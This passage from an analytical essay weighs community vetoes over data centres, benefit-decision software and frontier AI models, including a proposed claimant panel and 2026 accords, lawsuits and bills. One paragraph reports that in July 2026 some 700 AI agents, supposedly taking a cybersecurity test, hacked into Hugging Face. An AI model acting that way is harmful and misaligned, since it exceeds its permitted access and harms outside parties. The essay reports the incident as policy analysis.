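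Making developers pay the costs they cause would partly address both concerns. In 2026 the House of Representatives overwhelmingly passed a bill that would make state regulators consider charging data centres for the electricity costs they create, according to News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026). CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans* (2026) reports that a Democratic senator blocked it because he thought it was too weak. In November members of both parties introduced a House version of the Data Center Community Empowerment Act, which Congressman Sam Liccardo's *New Bipartisan Bill Will Empower Communities Facing Data Center Development* (2026) presents as a way to strengthen communities. SemiAnalysis expects developers to cope much more easily with conditions, such as paying for grid upgrades, than with a pause, because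 they can meet a condition and keep building.

### What a town can't veto

Residents can refuse a data centre, but they get no say over the models that run in it. Zoning law regulates land use, so a board that rejected a data centre because it disliked the software would have trouble defending its decision in court. The company could also run the same model in another data centre. A computer in Saline Township could score a tenant in Ohio or a welfare applicant in Amsterdam, neither of whom can vote in the Michigan township.

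People who object to AI itself therefore have to argue about water and noise, which a developer may be able to fix. Iceotope says towns still reject plans that include closed-loop cooling and noise limits. Some residents may object to more than the building, or may not believe the developer's promises.

If enough towns and states refused data centres, a shortage of computers could slow AI development everywhere. But that would be a crude way to protect the people AI affects, because it would hold back a model that reads X-rays along with one that wrongly rejects tenants. Companies would still choose which models to run on the computers they had.

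## What a veto over high-stakes AI would involve

Several writers have proposed vetoes over AI itself, not just over data centers. These proposals work best where one organization uses a system on a known group of people, such as benefit claimants. They are much harder to apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, because those affect nearly everyone.

### What the proposals would let people block

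The most detailed proposal is in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, which mainly concerns university research that could end up in weapons or surveillance. Under it, a committee could stop a university from transferring or deploying a technology, but not stop researchers from studying it or publishing. The committee could act only on risks listed in advance, such as autonomous weapons without meaningful human control.

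The paper's sample committee has three faculty researchers, two ethicists or policy experts, two community representatives and a lawyer. It has 30 days to decide, and a veto takes five of the eight votes. An appeals board can reverse a veto because of an error, and the committee reconsiders each veto every year. The paper calls for affected populations to "directly hold veto authority", but the two community representatives would need three other members to agree before they could veto anything.

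The paper also contains a small mathematical model in which vetoes greatly reduce harm. Without a veto, n organizations split responsibility, and the enforceable share is αⁿ⁻¹/n, where α is the chance that each organization coordinates with the next. With the paper's defaults of α = 0.95 and n = 6, it is about 0.13. Each institution also chooses how far to hold back from military work, on a scale from 0 to 1. It weighs the funding it would lose against the prestige it would gain, and with the default values every institution settles at 0.15. Even if all of them document the risks fully, they prevent 0.13 × 0.15, or about 2%, of the harm, which leaves harm at 98 out of 100.

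The model represents a veto by setting the enforceable share to 1 and restraint to the level the veto is meant to enforce. If that level is 0.8, harm falls to 20. The improvement comes entirely from these two settings, so the result is built into the model's assumptions. If the veto requires restraint of 0.8 but is no easier to enforce than the rules it replaced, harm falls only to about 90. A useful model would have to include what makes a veto enforceable, because a government that can manufacture consent, as villagers in Odisha allege, can make a veto worthless.

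*Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* would give vetoes to existing bodies. American tribal governments control their own internal affairs, so a tribe can already refuse software for distributing its benefits or enrolling its members. A tribe's power can also extend to outsiders. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the prosecution of two non-Indians who ran a bar on a reservation after the tribe had denied them a licence.

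Tenant councils have much less power. Federal rules require housing providers only to give "reasonable consideration" to tenant organizations' concerns. The article would give the councils a veto over some housing software, but it leaves open whether the law can delegate such a power to them. The 1928 ruling against Seattle's neighbour-consent rule raises a similar doubt. A group's right to decide also doesn't protect every member. In one case the article cites, the Supreme Court let a tribe deny membership to the children of women who had married outside the tribe, but not to the children of men who had done the same.

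In *Beyond the Façade*, Van Geuns (2025) wants public oversight boards that can veto uses of AI. Affected communities could also halt a system after its launch, and an audit that found it structurally racist would have the legal force to shut it down. These powers would deal with software that changes after people have consented to it. But the essay doesn't specify who would sit on the boards or how many members would have to agree.

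A "right to AI" is weaker in practice than its name suggests. In *Position*, Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) describe four levels of public power over AI, from consumers who can fill in a survey to citizens who oversee its deployment, but they recommend starting with local councils that only advise and might gain authority later. In *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism*, Mushkani (2026) works out a version for city software that maps or scores streets. The city must decide at fixed points whether to continue, and there are triggers for a pause, such as a cluster of complaints. A standing body of participants can recommend a pause, but a city council committee authorizes high-impact uses. San Diego's privacy board had a role similar to the standing body's.

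### The case against

Philosophers disagree about whether the public should take a larger part in governing AI. *Against “Democratizing AI”* (Himmelreich, 2022) raises five objections. One, as summarised in *Beyond Participatory AI* (Maas and Moreno Inglés, 2024), is that participation is slow and expensive and can lead to worse decisions, so it needs a special justification, such as the presence of coercion. Himmelreich thinks AI is coercive only in institutions that were already coercive, such as courts and public administration. Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that people in modern societies can't opt out of AI, and they favour participation by representative groups instead of everyone. *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues, 2025) describes eight common sceptical arguments as misconceptions.

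Himmelreich's test supports a veto for benefit claimants, because a welfare agency has great power over people who need its money. It gives less support to a veto for chatbot users, because they can close the chatbot. But the test is a poor fit for people harmed by someone else's chatbot, because they never chose to use it.

Companies may also use participation to make their own decisions look legitimate. Van Geuns complains that they fund advisory councils and then decide whether to listen to them. Companies also tend to choose the questions. Anthropic had 1,000 Americans propose and vote on rules for its model Claude, but *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen and Suzor, 2024) reports that AI companies seldom ask the public what to build. Bondre, writing for the Technical University of Munich's AI ethics institute, writes that people running even well-designed projects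 struggle to conclude "don't build this", because their funding depends on building something. A binding veto would solve this problem unless the company could choose who held it, as a developer largely did in Brooklyn.

Critics also doubt that ordinary people know enough to judge AI. Paid experts can explain how a system works, but people may have no clear preference about its details. When residents in Mushkani's Montréal project compared 2,100 pairs of AI-generated street images, they preferred neither image in 52% of cases. A vote on whether to use a system at all may be easier if people know what would replace it.

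Governments could also take control of a veto. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* acknowledges that they might use one to suppress research into their own wrongdoing, but argues that the alternative is no constraint on military AI. This is overstated, because legislation, lawsuits and the export controls that the paper itself praises are also constraints. The paper also gives too little weight to lost benefits. It calls a review of 30 to 60 days modest, but that is only the delay for a project that passes, and all the benefits of a refused project may be lost.

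Perhaps the most important objection is that elected governments should make these decisions. Politicians answer both to the people a system would benefit and to those it would harm, and voters can remove them. This is a good argument when most voters share the risk. It is weaker when the risk falls on benefit claimants, because most voters don't claim benefits and might accept more wrongful refusals in return for lower taxes.

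### Software that decides benefit claims

Suppose a city wants AI to decide claims for housing benefit, and 500 households apply each month. Only one agency would use the software, and it knows who the claimants are. It can correct a wrong refusal by paying the arrears, though perhaps not before the family loses its home. These conditions suit a veto unusually well, and the rules might look like this:

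| Feature | Rule |
|---|---|
| Electorate | Everyone who received the benefit, or applied and was refused, in the past two years |
| Holder | A paid panel of 15 people, drawn by lot from the electorate, which decides by majority |
| Information | The panel sees the contract, the data used and the error rates before the city buys, and the city pays for the panel's expert |
| Independent testing | An outside tester runs the software on real claims while caseworkers still make the decisions |
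| Time limit | Four months, starting when the expert confirms that the documents are complete |
| Deadlock rule | The city may revise its proposal once; after that, a conciliation committee like those for German works councils decides |
| Review date | Consent ends after a year, or earlier if the software changes significantly |

An election would probably draw few voters and favour people who already belong to organizations. A lottery avoids both problems but can miss small groups. If 5% of claimants are refugees, a random panel of 15 has a 46% chance of including none (0.95¹⁵), so the lottery would need quotas. People who will first apply next year aren't on any list, and recent applicants are the best available substitute.

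The panel would decide as a body because, if each claimant had a separate veto, at least one would almost certainly refuse. Individuals would keep their existing rights. In the United States, for example, *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) requires a hearing before the government cuts off someone's welfare, and the panel couldn't waive that hearing on anyone's behalf.

The test has to be large enough to find unfairness. Suppose the software wrongly refuses 4% of men who apply and 6% of women. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level, the tester needs about 1,900 claims from each group, or 3,800 in all. Amsterdam's trial of Smart Check was less than half that size. Collecting 3,800 new claims would take this city nearly eight months, so the tester would have to include past claims. Someone would also have to recheck each claim carefully to establish the right answer.

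If the panel misses its deadline, the dispute goes to the committee, so a missed deadline counts as neither consent nor refusal. The committee might let the software approve claims but leave every refusal to a caseworker. If the software approved 70% of claims, caseworkers would have 150 a month to decide instead of 500. Most of the remaining risk would be wrongful approvals, which cost taxpayers money but don't leave a family unable to pay rent. A simpler deadlock rule would let the city council override the panel, but then the panel would have little bargaining power, since the council probably wants the savings.

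The panel could negotiate only over the software and its safeguards. Otherwise it might withhold consent to get higher benefits, even if the software did no harm. The city would have to keep enough caseworkers to return to the old process. If it dismissed them all, the panel would have to choose a year later between the software and long delays.

A veto can also hurt claimants. Suppose the software would cut the wait for a decision from eight weeks to one. During a four-month review, 2,000 households would each wait seven weeks longer. If caseworkers wrongly refuse 6% of applications and the software would wrongly refuse only 4%, the review would also cause 40 additional wrongful refusals. If the rates are reversed, blocking the software would prevent 120 wrongful refusals a year. Panel members would have good reason to consider both possibilities, because they have been through the process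 themselves.

### Releasing a frontier model

When a company wants to release a new frontier model, nobody can list the people it will affect. Cohen and Suzor describe the boundaries of the public for such models as "fluid, shifting and expanding over time", because people keep finding new uses for them. Maas and Moreno Inglés note that empowering the people affected is easier for a narrow medical system than for one used in public administration, and hardest for a system with global reach, such as ChatGPT.

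The benefits and risks also fall on different people. The model might help a doctor diagnose one person, put a translator out of work and help a criminal steal a shopper's bank details. The shopper may never have used the model, so a vote among users would leave her out. If patients, translators and shoppers each had a veto, one group or another would block almost every model.

A veto over release would also come too late for some risks, because companies can use a model internally without telling the public that it exists. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that such incidents have increased fears of AI escaping human control. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated the break-in that August and found that about 700 agents had taken part. The agents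 were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test, so a veto over public release would not have covered what they were doing.

A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers. But if it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that store what the model has learned), anyone can keep a copy, so the release can't be undone. The case for requiring consent in advance is therefore much stronger for published weights.

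Refusing an AI model is less useful when a rival can release a similar one, just as refusing a data centre is less useful when it can move to the next town. If another company releases an equally capable model six months later, blocking the first one prevents only six months of harm and deprives the public of only six months of benefits. Competition therefore weakens the argument against a veto as well as the argument for it. However, the rival may be less careful than the company that was blocked.

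Delaying the model's release could lead to deaths. Suppose the model would prevent 1,000 deaths a month by improving medical care, but releasing it carries a 1% chance of a disaster that kills a million people, which is 10,000 expected deaths. During a three-month test, 3,000 people would die whom the model would have saved, so the test is worthwhile if it removes more than 30% of the risk. During a year-long test, 12,000 would die, which is too many even if the test removes all the risk. But if the chance of disaster is 2%, the expected deaths rise to 20,000, and a year-long test is worthwhile if it removes more than 60% of the risk.

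Nobody can estimate these numbers well, and reasonable people disagree about them by much more than a factor of two. The patients whom the model would have saved and the victims of a disaster that may never happen can't come to a hearing, because they don't know who they are, so some other body has to decide for them.

| Possible holder | Whom it represents | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
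| Legislature | A country's voters | Voters can remove its members | Too slow to judge every new model |
| Citizens' assembly | A random sample of residents | Members don't need donors or re-election | Depends on others for its information |
| Regulator | The people whom the law tells it to protect | Can test secret models and act within days | Relies on the companies' cooperation and may come to share their views |
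| Group of states | The member governments | Can restrain rivals in several countries | Members can block decisions or leave |

A legislature is the most legitimate of the four within its own borders, but it has no authority over foreign companies, and foreigners can't vote for it. A citizens' assembly could debate how much risk is acceptable in return for better medicine, but it would be less suited to judging whether a particular safety test was sound.

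Regulators are biased toward refusal because the public will blame them for a disaster they approved, but probably not for the death of a patient whom a blocked model could have saved. The law could partly correct this by requiring regulators to publish an estimate of the benefits lost with each refusal.

The history of nuclear weapons suggests what a group of states could achieve. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites but must refer violations to the UN Security Council, where powerful countries can protect themselves and their allies. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. Even so, the number of nuclear-armed states has risen only from five to nine since the treaty took effect, while some forecasters expected 20 to 30 or more by the 1980s. The treaty may not be the only reason. A similar agreement on AI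 would be harder to enforce in one respect, because copying an AI model's files is much easier than building a bomb.

A regulator seems the best holder of a veto over individual models, with the legislature deciding which models need approval and how much risk to accept. An assembly drawn by lot could debate the acceptable level of risk in public before the legislature voted. Independent testers with access to the records of past incidents would examine a model before the company let it work unsupervised on the company's own computers.

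The regulator might have 60 days to object to a model that the company could still switch off, and silence would count as consent. If the company wanted to publish the model's weights, silence would count as refusal. The company could appeal a decision to a court, which would have to rule within a month. Approval would expire after six months, though this would have little effect on weights that people had already downloaded.

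In this design, affected people could have a right to demand a review, but they would not hold the veto themselves. A patients' group might use that right to challenge a refusal, and victims of a cyberattack might use it to challenge an approval. This is similar to what Cohen and Suzor call public contestability. They argue that it requires people to be able to organize, a separation of powers, and independent sources of information.

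The design would still do little about companies abroad. The few countries where most frontier developers are based could agree to respect one another's refusals. This would be easier to reach than a global agreement, but it would leave most of the world's people without a say.

### Who can stop a frontier model in late 2026

The company that builds a model can stop it at any stage, and nobody outside can do so as easily. Swenson reports that some chief executives support slowing development so that safety measures can catch up. But a company that pauses alone risks losing customers and staff to its rivals.

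President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on 29 September 2026. According to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* notes that the accord creates no binding rules. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

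The accord may become stricter. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to turn it into regulation. In December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. An auditor can usefully warn a board that a model is dangerous, but the board still decides what to do. None of the accord's main elements gives affected people a vote.

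Courts can order a company to stop. On 12 November 2026, non-profit organizations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI (Public Citizen, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*, 2026).

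The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the complaint lists five allegedly unlawful practices, including developing superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones. By 13 November, no court had ruled on the claims and no defendant had filed a response.

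If the plaintiffs won, a judge could stop work at five of the leading companies. That would affect people everywhere, as the Dutch ruling against SyRI affected everyone the system might have investigated. But the public didn't choose the four plaintiffs, and patients who wanted the models would have to ask the court to hear their views. Companies outside the case could continue their work.

New legislation could give governments a clearer power. Swenson reports that Congress has so far stopped short of regulating AI, though this may change now that the Democrats have won control of it. One possible template is a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published in October 2026. Under the bill, the government could block an AI model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its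 leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite a provision that would override some state laws.

The court test would protect companies from arbitrary bans, and so also protect people who need what the models can do. But a model could be released unless the government proved its case. "Imminent" would be hard to prove for a risk that may take months to appear, and wrongly refusing people benefits would not count as catastrophic. Officials and judges would make the decision, so people who expected harm from a model would have to persuade the government to act, much as OQ had to ask a data protection authority to act on her credit score.

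The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission restrict a general-purpose model or order its withdrawal from the EU market. Bondre points out that the Act's main provisions on managing risk and assessing effects on rights don't require public participation. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI then withdrew ChatGPT from Italy for about four weeks, though it remained available almost everywhere else.

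Affected people therefore have no formal veto over a frontier model under any of these arrangements. They can vote for politicians, bring lawsuits and answer surveys. US surveys suggest that many would like more restraint. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast and only 8% said too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 73% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

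These polls are good evidence of opinion, but they don't amount to consent or refusal. They asked about AI in general, whereas a veto would concern a particular model with known test results. Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast might still vote to release a model that detects cancer early. Opinion also differs between countries. In Ipsos's 32-country survey, *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while those in Europe and North America were more nervous. If American voters blocked a model, they might also block it for people elsewhere who wanted it.
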